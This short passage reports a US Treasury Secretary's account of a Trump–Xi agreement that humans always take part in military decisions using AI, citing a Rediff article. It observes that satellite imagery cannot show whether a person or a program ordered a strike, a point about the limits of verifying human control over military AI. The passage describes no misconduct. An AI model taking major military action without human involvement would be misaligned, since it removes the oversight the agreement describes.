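After the Shenzhen summit in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Satellites could photograph the aircraft and missiles involved in such an action, but the images would not show whether a person or a program had ordered it.
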